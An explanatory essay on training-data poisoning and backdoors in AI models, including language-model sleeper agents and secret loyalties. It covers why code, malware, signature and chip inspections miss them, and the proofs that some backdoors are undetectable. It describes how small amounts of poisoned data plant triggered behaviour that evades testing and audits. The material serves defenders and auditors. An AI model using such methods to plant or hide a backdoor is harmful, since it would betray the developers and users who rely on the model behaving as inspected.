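# Why backdoors in training data are hard to detect, and why code and hardware scanning misses them

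## How training data can plant a backdoor

A backdoor in an AI model is hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model works as its developer intended. Some authors call a backdoor a trojan, and a language model that has one a sleeper agent. The behaviour that the trigger switches on, called the target behaviour, can be almost anything the model is able to do, such as misclassifying an image or writing insecure code.

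Attackers can plant a backdoor in more than one way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists three shared resources that an attacker can tamper with: the software tools for building models, models that somebody else has already trained, and datasets. Tampering with a dataset, known as data poisoning, means adding or altering training examples so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. This is hard for a security team to detect because it adds no foreign code. The developer's own software builds the backdoor during ordinary training, on sound chips.

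### Code and weights

A model consists of code and weights. The code is an ordinary program that specifies a sequence of arithmetic operations, and the weights are numbers used in those operations. A large model has billions of weights. In a simple neural network, each layer takes a list of numbers *a* from the layer before and computes φ(*wa* + *b*), where φ is a fixed function. The programmer chooses φ and the number of layers, but nobody sets the weights, *w* and *b*, by hand. Much the same code can classify traffic signs with one set of weights and handwritten digits with another, so nobody can tell which task a model performs by reading its code.

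Training sets the model's weights. The developer collects examples, each an input x_i with a correct answer z_i, and starts with more or less random weights. A program repeatedly runs the model on some of the examples, measures how far its answers are from the correct ones, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the gap. Formally, the program adjusts the weights θ to make the sum of L(F_θ(x_i), z_i) over all the examples as small as it can, where F_θ(x_i) is the model's answer and L, the loss, measures the gap. For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the correct answer is the text that comes next.

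Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, contrast this with conventional software, whose developers write explicit instructions. The contrast matters because the sum includes a poisoned example in the same way as an honest one, regardless of who supplied each example or why.

### A sticker on a stop sign

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) credits *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) with the first backdoor poisoning attack, though it traces poisoning in general to a 2006 attack on software that generates signatures of computer worms. Gu and colleagues used a standard network for finding and classifying objects in photographs, and 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs in three classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They added pictures to the training set that showed stop signs with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note, and labelled those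 pictures as speed limits, without changing the network's design.

A network trained on clean data classified 90.0% of clean test pictures correctly, and the network with the backdoor classified 89.3% correctly. But the backdoored network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A network with a backdoor triggered by a picture of a flower instead of the square classified 90.2% of clean pictures correctly, slightly more than the network trained on clean data.

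The averages obscure a drop in accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the class that had received the wrongly labelled pictures. Accuracy on these signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9% when the backdoor's trigger was the yellow square, and to 76.3% when it was a third sticker, a picture of a bomb. But 76.3% looks suspicious only in comparison with 88.3%, and someone who has obtained a single model from elsewhere usually has no comparable model known to be free of backdoors.

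Why the overall score barely moves is mostly a matter of arithmetic. If a share *q* of the test pictures contain the trigger, the measured accuracy is

(1 − *q*) × (accuracy on clean pictures) + *q* × (accuracy on triggered pictures).

Test sets consist of ordinary pictures, so *q* is zero or close to it, and the second term has almost no effect on the score, however badly the network does on pictures with a yellow square. If one test picture in a thousand showed a yellow square and the network got nine in ten of those wrong, a score of 90% would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

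The trigger also allows the network to stay accurate on clean pictures. If someone relabelled plain stop signs as speed limits, the poisoned examples would contradict the honest ones, and the network could fit one group only by fitting the other less well. Its accuracy on ordinary stop signs would fall, and the test would show it. With the sticker, the two groups of pictures differ in a visible feature, so there are weights that fit both. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons, the network's elementary computing units, that became active only when the sticker was in the picture. The network had in effect learned to detect the sticker, although its design made no provision for this.

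*BadNets* involves slightly more than data poisoning. Gu and colleagues assumed that a customer hires an untrusted firm to train the model, and that the firm can also change the training settings, which they did in some experiments with handwritten digits. Later work removes this control. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) assumes a standard training process. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the attacker can only supply text, at most 0.1% of the total, and has no access to the model's design, the training infrastructure or the system where the model is deployed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues planted working backdoors using only altered documents, and 250 were enough for language models of up to 13 billion weights.

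### The definition, and two ways to measure it

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, put the general idea into one line. Write p(y | x) for the probability that a model gives output y to input x. A model has a backdoor with trigger T if

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) when T is in x, and p(y | x) = p_b(y | x) otherwise.

Here p_b is the baseline policy, the model's normal way of responding, and p_t is the target policy. The definition uses probabilities because a language model can answer the same request in many ways, so the target behaviour may be a tendency rather than a fixed output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) gives a harmless example in which the model, when a request contains a certain string, answers the question as usual but adds a fact about whales after its first sentence. The string is the trigger. The whale fact is part of the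 target behaviour described by p_t, so asking the model about whales would not activate the backdoor.

Two rates describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour. The false trigger rate is the share of clean inputs on which it shows that behaviour. This differs from a detector's false positive rate, which is the share of clean documents or clean models that the detector wrongly flags. The numbers below are invented results for four traffic-sign models, each tested on 1,000 plain stop signs and 1,000 stop signs with a sticker.

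| Invented model | Plain stop signs classified as speed limits | Stickered stop signs classified as speed limits | False trigger rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 6 | 9 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Precise backdoor | 7 | 930 | 0.7% | 93.0% |
| Leaky backdoor | 210 | 950 | 21.0% | 95.0% |
| Weak backdoor | 6 | 140 | 0.6% | 14.0% |

An ordinary test covers only the plain signs. It would expose the leaky backdoor at once, but the first two models would differ by only one sign in a thousand, which is noise. The last column separates those two easily, but nobody can compute it without already having the trigger or something close to it.

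Real backdoors can be as precise as the second row. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 language models to repeat a hostile sentence whenever the trigger was present, a test case from the 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*. Every model had an attack success rate above 96%. Most had a false trigger rate of zero, and the highest was 7%. The results were less precise when the target behavior was less specific. When they trained Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, to write insecure code in response to a trigger, the attack success rate was about 88% and the false trigger rate was about 15%. Models write some insecure code even without a backdoor, so a false trigger rate of zero was presumably impossible in that test.

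The definition's condition "when T is in x" is also somewhat idealised, since a model may react to inputs that don't contain the exact trigger. Souly and colleagues therefore add a third measure, near-trigger accuracy, which is the share of inputs containing a similar but different cue on which the model still behaves normally. It stayed high in their experiments, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often worked too. In the smallest model they tested for this, a single one of the trigger's five tokens (words or pieces of words) set off the behaviour about half the time. This helps defenders, because they don't need to recover the trigger exactly.

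### Phrases, topics and situations

A trigger can be more general than a specific string. Gu and colleagues wrote the condition as a function P(x) that equals 1 when the input has some secret property and 0 otherwise. How hard a backdoor is to find depends a good deal on what kind of property it is.

When the trigger is a fixed phrase, P amounts to a text search. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* distinguishes rare strings, which the attacker has to place somewhere the model will read them, from ordinary strings that appear in normal use. An ordinary string looks innocent and works without any further access to the victim's machine. In images, the equivalent of an ordinary string is a physical object, such as the sunglasses and earrings that NIST cites as triggers in face-recognition systems.

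A topic is a looser trigger. P might equal 1 for every question about a certain company, in any wording and any language, so triggered inputs need not share any particular word. A situation is looser still, since the model has to infer it. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a coding model that recognises from context that it is working on government software. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour one politician when the user expressed certain extreme views. They call this a narrow secret loyalty, where a secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. They place it on a spectrum between the fixed-trigger backdoor and a broader loyalty that appears in many circumstances.

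Much of the work on detection deals with triggers that are fixed phrases or close to them. NIST points out that trigger reconstruction, which works backwards from a model to an input that sets off its backdoor, generally assumes a fixed pattern. If the trigger is a situation, there may be no string to reconstruct.

### Who can reach the training data

Developers usually train language models in two stages, and different people can tamper with each. The first stage, pretraining, often uses trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the public web. Anyone who can publish or edit a web page can in principle contribute to this data. Banerjee and Aarne describe such an attacker's position as "spray and pray", because the developer may filter out the planted text or never select it.

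Fine-tuning follows, using a much smaller and more carefully curated set of examples to teach the model to follow instructions and decline certain requests. Sources differ on how easily outsiders can tamper with this data. Banerjee and Aarne say that most of it is private and that poisoning it mostly takes an insider, with exceptions such as developers who train on their users' ratings. NIST notes that developers may deliberately collect instruction and feedback data from many people. Souly and colleagues write that an attacker might infiltrate outside contractors, but that the practicality of this is less well studied than that of poisoning web data. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* includes a scenario in which a developer downloads a fine-tuning set from a public repository. Describing the risk as an insider threat therefore seems fair for a large laboratory that makes its own data,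 but too narrow for nearly everyone else.

### Three inspectors

What an inspector can find depends on what they can access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish black-box access, which only allows someone to send inputs and see outputs, from white-box access, which gives access to the weights and the model's internal activity. They put training data, source code and documentation in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also excludes training data from white-box access, whereas *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) includes it. Access to the training data matters a lot for finding backdoors, because the poisoned examples may be the only place where the trigger and the target behaviour can be seen together.

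Researchers have built backdoors whose trigger and target behaviour appear in none of the training examples. Access to the training data can still help a great deal. Lamerton and Roger found poisoned examples by having a language model rate samples of the training set, but mostly found nothing in audits where they could only query the model.

Backdoors are hardest to find for an inspector who can only query the model. Casper and colleagues note that there are too many possible inputs to search exhaustively. Language models commonly have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows more than 10²² possible five-token triggers. Trying them all at a million queries a second would take about a billion years. The search is much shorter if fragments of a trigger also work, but the inspector still has to recognise the target behaviour when it appears.

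| Inspector | Can check | Cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the training data | Whether examples pair an odd cue with an odd answer; where each example came from, if there is a provenance record (a tamper-resistant account of the data's origin and changes) | What the model actually learned from the data |
| Holds only the weights (white-box) | Outputs and internal activity on any chosen input; candidate triggers, by reconstruction; the effect of further training; differences from a clean reference model, if there is one | Which examples shaped the weights, and who supplied them |
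| Can only send queries (black-box) | Outputs on the inputs that the inspector thinks to try | Behaviour on all other inputs; internal activity; the origin of the data |

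## What code and hardware inspections check, and why they miss learned behaviour

Security teams were inspecting programs, files and chips long before large AI models existed, and they now apply the same methods to AI systems. In each method, the inspector compares an object with a standard, which may be a rule, a list of known threats, an earlier copy or a design.

In a February 2026 blog post, Microsoft distinguishes two ways of tampering with a language model. An attacker can put ordinary malware in the code that runs the model, and malware scanners are part of the first line of defence against this. An attacker can also poison the model during training, which puts the backdoor in the weights, so a scanner has no malicious code to find.

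### What each inspection compares

In a source review, a programmer reads the code and checks that it does what it is supposed to do. Static analysis automates part of this work by applying a list of rules to the code without running it. One such rule is that text from a stranger must never reach a command that deletes files.

Code and hardware inspections both have plenty to examine in an AI system, though most of the code is not specific to any one model. *Poison in the Well*, a CSET report (Lohn, 2021), recounts how Google's engineers realised in 2016 that they could replace 500,000 lines of translation code with 500 lines and a neural network. Those 500 lines call on TensorFlow, a machine-learning library with 2.5 million lines of code. TensorFlow's security page listed 34 vulnerabilities for 2020.

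Reviewers also miss backdoors in ordinary code. Lohn describes an unauthorised password that went unnoticed for two years in the software of Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment, because it looked like the debugging code that programmers often use. Once someone noticed the password, they could delete that line of code, but a learned backdoor has no line of code to delete.

A malware scanner compares the contents of a file with patterns from known malicious programs and with lists of suspicious operations. Some file formats used for model weights can also contain programs. Python programmers often save models in the Pickle format, which stores an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. These instructions can call other functions on the computer, so just opening the file can run an attacker's code.

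*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a review from Sandia National Laboratories, reports that more than 100 malicious models were found in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. These files exploited the weakness in Pickle, and people were still finding similar ones a year later. Lambda layers, which are small custom functions stored inside a model, create a similar risk. Newer versions of Keras, a popular library, have a safe mode that addresses this risk, but they also load files from older versions, which can bring the weakness back.

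A format that stores only numbers and a description of their layout avoids the problem, because loading the file runs no code from it. Smith and Ingram write that alternatives to the risky formats are limited and that the AI community has mostly cared about performance. But even a numbers-only format would not keep out a learned backdoor, because the backdoor is also stored as numbers.

A software bill of materials is an inventory of a program's components and their versions. An inspector checks it against databases of known flaws and the organisation's rules about suppliers. It is most useful when somebody discovers a flaw in a widely used component. In 2019, researchers found a vulnerability with a severity of 9.8 out of 10 in NumPy, a numerical library that most major machine-learning frameworks depend on. A team with an inventory could look up which of its systems included NumPy.

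Lohn proposed that inventories should also cover datasets and pretrained models. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025), a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, also mentions the idea of asking suppliers for an "AI bill of materials". Such a list would help a developer find every model trained on a dataset that later proved to be poisoned, but it would not reveal the poisoning. The list may also be false. Lohn points out that a supplier could publish a clean dataset alongside a model it had trained on a malicious one.

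Hashes and digital signatures reveal changes to a file. A hash function *h* turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different string. A developer publishes *h*(F) for the file F. A customer who receives a file F′ computes *h*(F′) and accepts the file only if

*h*(F′) = *h*(F).

A 256-bit hash has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so an altered file has practically no chance of matching the original's hash by accident. But the hash function must also be secure. Lohn found that in 2021 machine-learning libraries generally didn't use hashes, and those that did often used MD5, which had been broken some 15 years earlier. An attacker can construct a harmless file and a malicious file with the same MD5 hash.

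A digital signature also identifies the signer. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend hashes and signatures as the most promising defence against a swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model separately and substitutes its weights for the legitimate ones. The operator would periodically compare the hash of the model in use with a reference hash. This is much harder during training, because the weights keep changing and there is no stable reference. Logging every training step would take a lot of storage. For a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, one copy of the weights is 140 gigabytes, so saving a copy at each of 100,000 steps would take 14 petabytes.

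Banerjee and Aarne also suggest making training exactly repeatable, so that an auditor could run it again and check that the same weights come out. This would expose swapped weights but not poisoned data, because repeating the training on the same data produces the same backdoor.

Legitimate changes also stop a model file from matching its signature. For example, developers often compress a model before deployment by rounding its weights, and the compressed file then needs a new signature. Smith and Ingram warn that attackers can target the conversion itself.

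Engineers inspect a chip by comparing it with a design they trust. In electrical testing, they feed signals into the chip and compare its outputs with the outputs expected from the design. In reverse engineering, they typically strip away the chip's layers, photograph each one and compare the circuits with the intended layout.

Electrical testing has the same difficulty as querying a model. A malicious circuit may respond only to a rare input, and there are too many inputs to try. Testing even a single multiplication on all 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of 32-bit numbers would take almost 600 years at a billion pairs per second. Stripping a chip destroys it, and the results reveal little about the next chip from the same factory. An X-ray technique from 2019 can image the circuits of an intact chip, but at the time it could only handle chips up to 12 millimetres across, and large AI processors are bigger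 than that.

Smith and Ingram note that malicious circuits in graphics processors and other AI accelerators could corrupt a model, leak information or even insert a backdoor. Such a backdoor would come from the hardware, and an inspector who had the chip's design would at least know to compare the chip with it.

### Two models that pass every check

Suppose a firm trains two models to distinguish stop signs from speed-limit signs. Both use the same architecture, file format, chips and loader (the program that reads the weights into memory). The firm trains Model A on clean pictures. Somebody has poisoned the training pictures for Model B, using the method of Gu and colleagues, by adding pictures of stop signs with a yellow square on them, labelled "speed limit".

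To keep the arithmetic short, let each model be a single equation:

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃

Here *x*₁ is 1 if the picture contains a red octagon, *x*₂ is 1 if it contains a white rectangle, and *x*₃ is 1 if it contains a yellow square. Otherwise each is 0. The program outputs "stop" if *s* is positive and "speed limit" if *s* is negative. In this example, training gives Model A the weights 2.0, −2.0 and 0.1, and Model B the weights 2.0, −2.0 and −5.0.

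| Picture | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stop sign | *s* = 2.0, "stop" | *s* = 2.0, "stop" |
| Plain speed-limit sign | *s* = −2.0, "speed limit" | *s* = −2.0, "speed limit" |
| Stop sign with a yellow square | *s* = 2.1, "stop" | *s* = −3.0, "speed limit" |

A code reviewer reads the same program in both cases. Its only branch tests whether *s* is positive, and neither model can work without it. A conventional backdoor would need another branch, such as "if there is a yellow square, output 'speed limit'". In Model B, the third weight has the same effect, but no programmer wrote it. The malware scanner finds three numbers in each file and no instructions.

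The chip also works correctly. For a stop sign with a yellow square, it adds 2.0 and −5.0 and gets −3.0. A chip that returned 2.1 would be defective. So the backdoor depends on sound hardware, just as the rest of the model does.

The two files contain different numbers, so their hashes differ. But a customer checks each file against the hash the firm signed for it, and both match. A valid signature shows that the file hasn't changed since the firm signed it, and the firm signed Model B after training, when the −5.0 was already there.

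An inspector can see what the −5.0 does in this example because there are only three weights and the inputs have names. In a real network the inputs are pixels or tokens, the effect of a trigger may be spread over many weights in several layers, and nobody has labelled the weights. A difference between the two sets of weights is not in itself a sign of poisoning, because two clean training runs normally end with different weights if they start from different random numbers.

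| Inspection | Model A | Model B | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source review and static analysis | Pass | Pass | A malicious condition or known type of flaw in the program |
| Malware scan of the model file | Pass | Pass | An executable payload in the file |
| Software bill of materials | Pass | Pass | A component with a known flaw, or from a forbidden supplier |
| Hash and signature of the loader | Match | Match | A loader that someone has tampered with |
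| Hash and signature of the weights | Match | Match | Weights that someone swapped or edited after signing |
| Chip inspection | Pass | Pass | A detectable departure from the trusted design |

The threats in the last column are worth checking for. Smith and Ingram recount that in late 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a major machine-learning library. An automatic installer used the malicious version instead of the genuine one, and the malicious package collected usernames and files from the machines it reached. Comparing its hash with the genuine component's would have exposed the substitution.

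Code inspection can catch some attacks that look like failures of the model. Lohn describes a flaw in how some libraries shrink pictures before passing them to a model. An attacker could use it to prepare an image that people see as a university campus but the model receives as a triceratops. Because the fault is in the library and not the model, defenders who know to look for the attack can easily detect and stop it.

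Clumsy tampering with weights also leaves traces. Banerjee and Aarne consider attackers who degrade a model by setting weights to zero or adding random noise to them. The zeros are visible in the file, and the noise causes a jump in the model's error that stands out against the developer's training records. A backdoor from poisoned data forms gradually during ordinary training, and the error on ordinary examples need not jump.

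### How the concern moved from code to data

Doubts about inspecting source code are much older than this problem. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described a backdoor in a compiler, a program that translates the source code people write into instructions a computer can run. He altered the compiler so that it recognised the source code of the Unix operating system's login program and produced a version that accepted a password of his choosing.

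Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this rule. So Thompson added a second rule, which made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both rules when compiling it. After compiling this version once, he could delete the rules from the source. Every later compiler built with the compiled version would contain the backdoor, even though its source code was clean.

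Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people who use untrusted code. He demonstrated this with a compiler, but wrote that he could have used an assembler, a loader or processor microcode, and that such bugs are harder to detect in lower-level programs.

A poisoned model closely resembles Thompson's compiler, since in both cases the reviewer reads one thing and the computer runs another. But Thompson's compiler contained instructions for inserting the password, and an expert could in principle have found them by examining the compiled program. A poisoned model has no lower level to examine than its weights, and they don't contain the condition that triggers the backdoor as a separate instruction.

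The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, warned in *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005) that "Trojan horses" could appear in military circuits because most of the leading chip factories were now abroad. It judged that neither electrical testing nor reverse engineering could reliably detect a compromised chip, and that nobody could add trust to a chip after it was made. The remaining option was to control who made the chips, which the Pentagon did through its Trusted Foundry Program, with IBM as the main supplier. From 2012 it required trusted suppliers for critical custom chips.

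The Pentagon had limited power over its suppliers. The Defense Science Board estimated that the Pentagon accounted for only 1–2% of worldwide chip demand. In late 2014, IBM announced plans to sell its chip business to a foreign-owned company. According to the National Academies, this voided the security clearance of both IBM sites. A later Defense Science Board task force rejected a Pentagon-owned factory as too expensive. It recommended a strategy that "does not rely exclusively on trust", as Circuits Assembly's *DoD Task Force Says No to Trusted Foundry* reported.

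Lohn extended this concern about suppliers to machine learning in 2021. The United States had lost trust in its chip supply as it lost its lead in manufacturing, and Lohn wanted it to avoid the same loss with shared datasets and models. He proposed a repository of known good versions and their hashes, and more competitions in detecting tampering. The only such competition he had found for pretrained models was TrojAI, a US government programme in which contestants inspect trained models and not their data. The repository is a sensible idea, but somebody must first establish that a model is good, and a hash only lets later users confirm that they have the version that was judged good.

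In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published the guidance *AI Data Security* with the FBI, the cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies reason that a model learns its decision logic from data, so an attacker who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic.

In their 2026 report, Banerjee and Aarne go further and propose four defences: secure the infrastructure, audit the data, audit the model, and monitor and restrict the model once it is in use. The last, which they call AI control, is designed for the possibility that the model is compromised despite the other three. They consider all four significantly underdeveloped. They also suggest a government could buy models from several developers and use them to check each other's work, so that one poisoned model would do less damage. The Pentagon eventually received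 similar advice about chips. If inspection is unreliable and no supplier is beyond doubt, the buyer has to plan for a bad component.

### How far ordinary data security goes

Sherman, by contrast, warns against treating everything about AI data as new. He divides the data side of an AI system into seven components, including training data, test data, weights and the software customers use to access a model. He compares the risks to each component with existing security standards and finds that many are ordinary risks with ordinary remedies. A company can encrypt the weights on its servers, limit which employees can change a dataset, and monitor its systems for leaks, using controls it may already use elsewhere.

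He finds at least two exceptions: poisoned training data and backdoors in neural networks. Encryption and access controls don't address a dataset that was already poisoned when the developer collected it. He concludes that these risks need their own protections, such as better filters for training data.

Smith and Ingram give another reason to take ordinary security seriously. They argue that attacks on the software around a model are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model itself, at least for an attacker who already has access to the system. The malicious files on Hugging Face support this, since the people who made them only had to exploit a known weakness in a file format.

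This is consistent with Banerjee and Aarne's complaint that the integrity of AI systems gets too little attention. Sherman fears that organisations will neglect remedies they already have, while Banerjee and Aarne fear that those remedies leave too much uncovered, and they can both be right. Sherman matched kinds of risk with kinds of control but did not measure how often any control stops an attack, so his report supports a claim about which risks the controls cover but provides little evidence of how well they work.

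Ordinary controls do work against some poisoning. If an employee alters a stored dataset, a hash check reveals the change and restricted access narrows the list of suspects. Hashes can also help with public datasets that consist of links to web content, which may change after the curator adds the link. If the curator recorded a hash of the original, a developer can discard anything that no longer matches.

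A hash check detects only tampering that happened after somebody recorded the hash. An item that was already poisoned will still match. The NSA and its partners point out that data a developer collects directly from the open web has no original, curated version to hash.

### What official guidance asks for

The NSA and its partners wrote the May 2025 guidance mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, among them defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. It is a set of recommended practices. A large part of it concerns records and signatures:

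- Organisations should use data from authoritative sources where they can, and keep a provenance record in a signed ledger that allows new entries but no changes to old ones.
- They should use hashes to check that data has not changed in storage or in transit.
- Whoever creates a dataset should sign the original, and anyone who revises it should sign the revision, using signature methods that can withstand quantum computers.
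- Developers should verify the database's certificate when they open it for a training run. If the check fails, they should abort the run and audit the whole database.

These measures make it harder to alter data unnoticed once the developer has it. They also help an investigator trace a poisoned example after someone has found it. But they don't show whether a correctly signed example is poisoned.

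The agencies also say that the developer of a foundation model, a general-purpose model that others build on, should certify that its training data contained no known compromised data. They advise customers to be cautious about any model without this assurance. Because the certificate covers only known compromises, a supplier can honestly sign one for a model whose backdoor nobody has discovered. Sherman recommends that government buyers also ask what a supplier has done to test for backdoors, though the answer is only as informative as the tests.

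Some of the recommendations do concern the content of the data. Developers should verify a dataset as far as possible before taking it in, search it for statistical anomalies, and filter out suspicious items before every round of training. With data from the open web, they might accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites, so that an attacker would have to tamper with many of them. But the agencies call filtering "a best-effort endeavor" and say that prescribing exact methods is impractical for now. They say developers should ideally publish test results that show how well their filters work.

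The agencies' advice on monitoring is less useful for detecting backdoors. They suggest that a slow decline in a model's performance probably means the world has changed since training, while an abrupt and dramatic change more likely indicates an attack. A model with a precise backdoor may show neither pattern, because it can keep performing normally on ordinary inputs.

The agencies' strictest recommendation is that organisations without the resources to check web data properly should not use web-crawled datasets until there is some infrastructure for establishing trust in them. A hospital that trains a small model on its own records could follow this advice, but the developer of a large language model would find it far harder because the pretraining data comes largely from the public web.

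## What has been proved about the limits of detection

No inspector can try every possible input to a language model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of five-token strings is

32,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²².

That is why trying every trigger would take the billion years mentioned earlier. There are about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token triggers, and the inspector doesn't know how long the trigger is.

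This is the worst case, in which only one string works and a wrong guess gives no hint of how close it was. Real triggers are often looser. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a fragment of the trigger could set off the behaviour. If one of the five tokens works on its own half the time, an inspector can try every token in the vocabulary ten times with 320,000 queries, which takes about a third of a second at a million queries a second.

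Clues from inside the model can shrink the search even when the whole trigger is needed to activate the backdoor. A combination lock with five dials and 32,000 positions on each has 3.4 × 10²² combinations. But if each dial clicks at its correct position, a thief needs at most 5 × 32,000 = 160,000 tries. An inspector with the weights can look for a similar clue by measuring whether changing one token makes a suspicious output slightly more likely. So the number of possible triggers isn't enough to prove that detection is impossible. A proof has to rule out such clues.

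### What it means for a backdoor to be undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved this for certain backdoors. In its example, a bank hires a firm to train a model that approves or refuses loans. An honest firm runs a program called Train and delivers a model *h*. A dishonest firm runs a different program, called Backdoor, delivers a model *h̃*, and keeps a secret key. With the key, the dishonest firm can change any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that *h̃* reverses its decision. The trigger can therefore differ from one input to the next, unlike the yellow square on the stop sign.

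The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the two programs' models apart. Formally, for every inspection algorithm A that runs in polynomial time, the difference

|Pr[A flags *h*] − Pr[A flags *h̃*]|

must be negligible. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, which one can think of as the length of the secret key. Negligible means that the difference eventually falls below 1/*n*, 1/*n*² and every other fraction of this form as *n* grows. Cryptographers call this computational indistinguishability. It leaves the inspector in a poor position: a detector with a false positive rate of 5% would also flag about 5% of the backdoored models, which is no better than flagging models at random.

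A backdoor is black-box undetectable if inspectors who can only query the model cannot detect it, and white-box undetectable if even inspectors who have all the weights cannot detect it.

### A backdoor that opens only to a signature

The black-box proof uses digital signatures, which also let a customer check who signed a model file. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

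Goldwasser and colleagues take any classifier *h* and define a second model, *h̃*, that treats part of its input as a signed message. If the signature is valid, *h̃* gives the answer the attacker chose. Otherwise, it gives the same answer as *h*.

Suppose an inspector could tell the two models apart by querying them. The inspector must have submitted an input on which they differ. Every such input contains a valid signature, so the inspector would have forged one without the secret key. If forgery is infeasible, then so is detection by queries. The inspector can't find a valid signature by gradual improvement, because an almost valid one gets the same response as random text. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help either, since an old signature doesn't allow anyone to sign a new message.

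The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them.

The restriction to queries matters because an inspector with the weights could find the part of the network that checks signatures, as Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026) point out in *Backdoors in ML Models*, a set of MIT lecture notes. They also describe a simple remedy, randomizing the part of each input that could hold a signature. This works only if the defender knows which part that is and the model can do without it. Further training is a less certain remedy, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any neural network can be rewritten as one of similar size that gives the same answers and that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves unchanged.

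### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

Their white-box result is much stronger, but it covers far fewer models. The main example is a method called random Fourier features. The program draws lists of random numbers *g*ᵢ and random offsets *b*ᵢ, never changes them, and uses them to compute features of the input *x*. The model's answer is the sign of

Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ)),

and training sets only the weights *w*ᵢ.

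An unmodified program draws the *g*ᵢ from a normal distribution (a bell curve). The backdoored one draws them from a distribution that looks the same in every direction except a secret one, along which the values cluster at regular intervals. Cryptographers call these distributions "Gaussian pancakes" because the points lie in thin parallel layers. The cosine also repeats at regular intervals, so the firm can use the secret direction to change any input slightly and reverse the sign of every feature, which reverses the model's answer.

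Anyone who knew the direction would see the layers at once, but for everyone else, telling the two distributions apart is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and one of these problems is to estimate the shortest distance between two grid points. Cryptographers rely on the same problems for encryption that should withstand quantum computers.

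The firm otherwise follows the agreed procedure on the bank's own data. The inspector can therefore have the weights, the training data and even the random numbers, and still be unable to tell whether the model has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar result for networks with one layer of random ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. That proof assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network.

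*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that these proofs apply only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. That distribution defines what a clean model should look like, but the weights of an ordinary trained model have no such formula. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that the key in the lattice version gives its owner no real advantage, because an efficient algorithm without the key can find inputs that fool the model at least as well.

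Bogdanov and colleagues' own result covers deep networks, under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* input numbers into *m*, the later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. This different kind of backdoor lets its owner change any input a great deal while barely changing the output, which could produce a false match in a system that compares images. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find pairs of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close.

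No inspector can reliably detect this backdoor, even with unlimited computing power, because the clean and backdoored models have almost the same probability distribution. If the first layer compresses *n* numbers into *m*, the gap between the two distributions is about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a layer that compresses 10,000 numbers into 100, the gap is about 0.1, and the best possible inspector would guess correctly about 55% of the time.

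| Result | What the planter controls | What the inspector has | Unproved assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature backdoor, any classifier | The finished model | Answers to queries | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features | The random numbers used in training | Weights and training data | Lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers |
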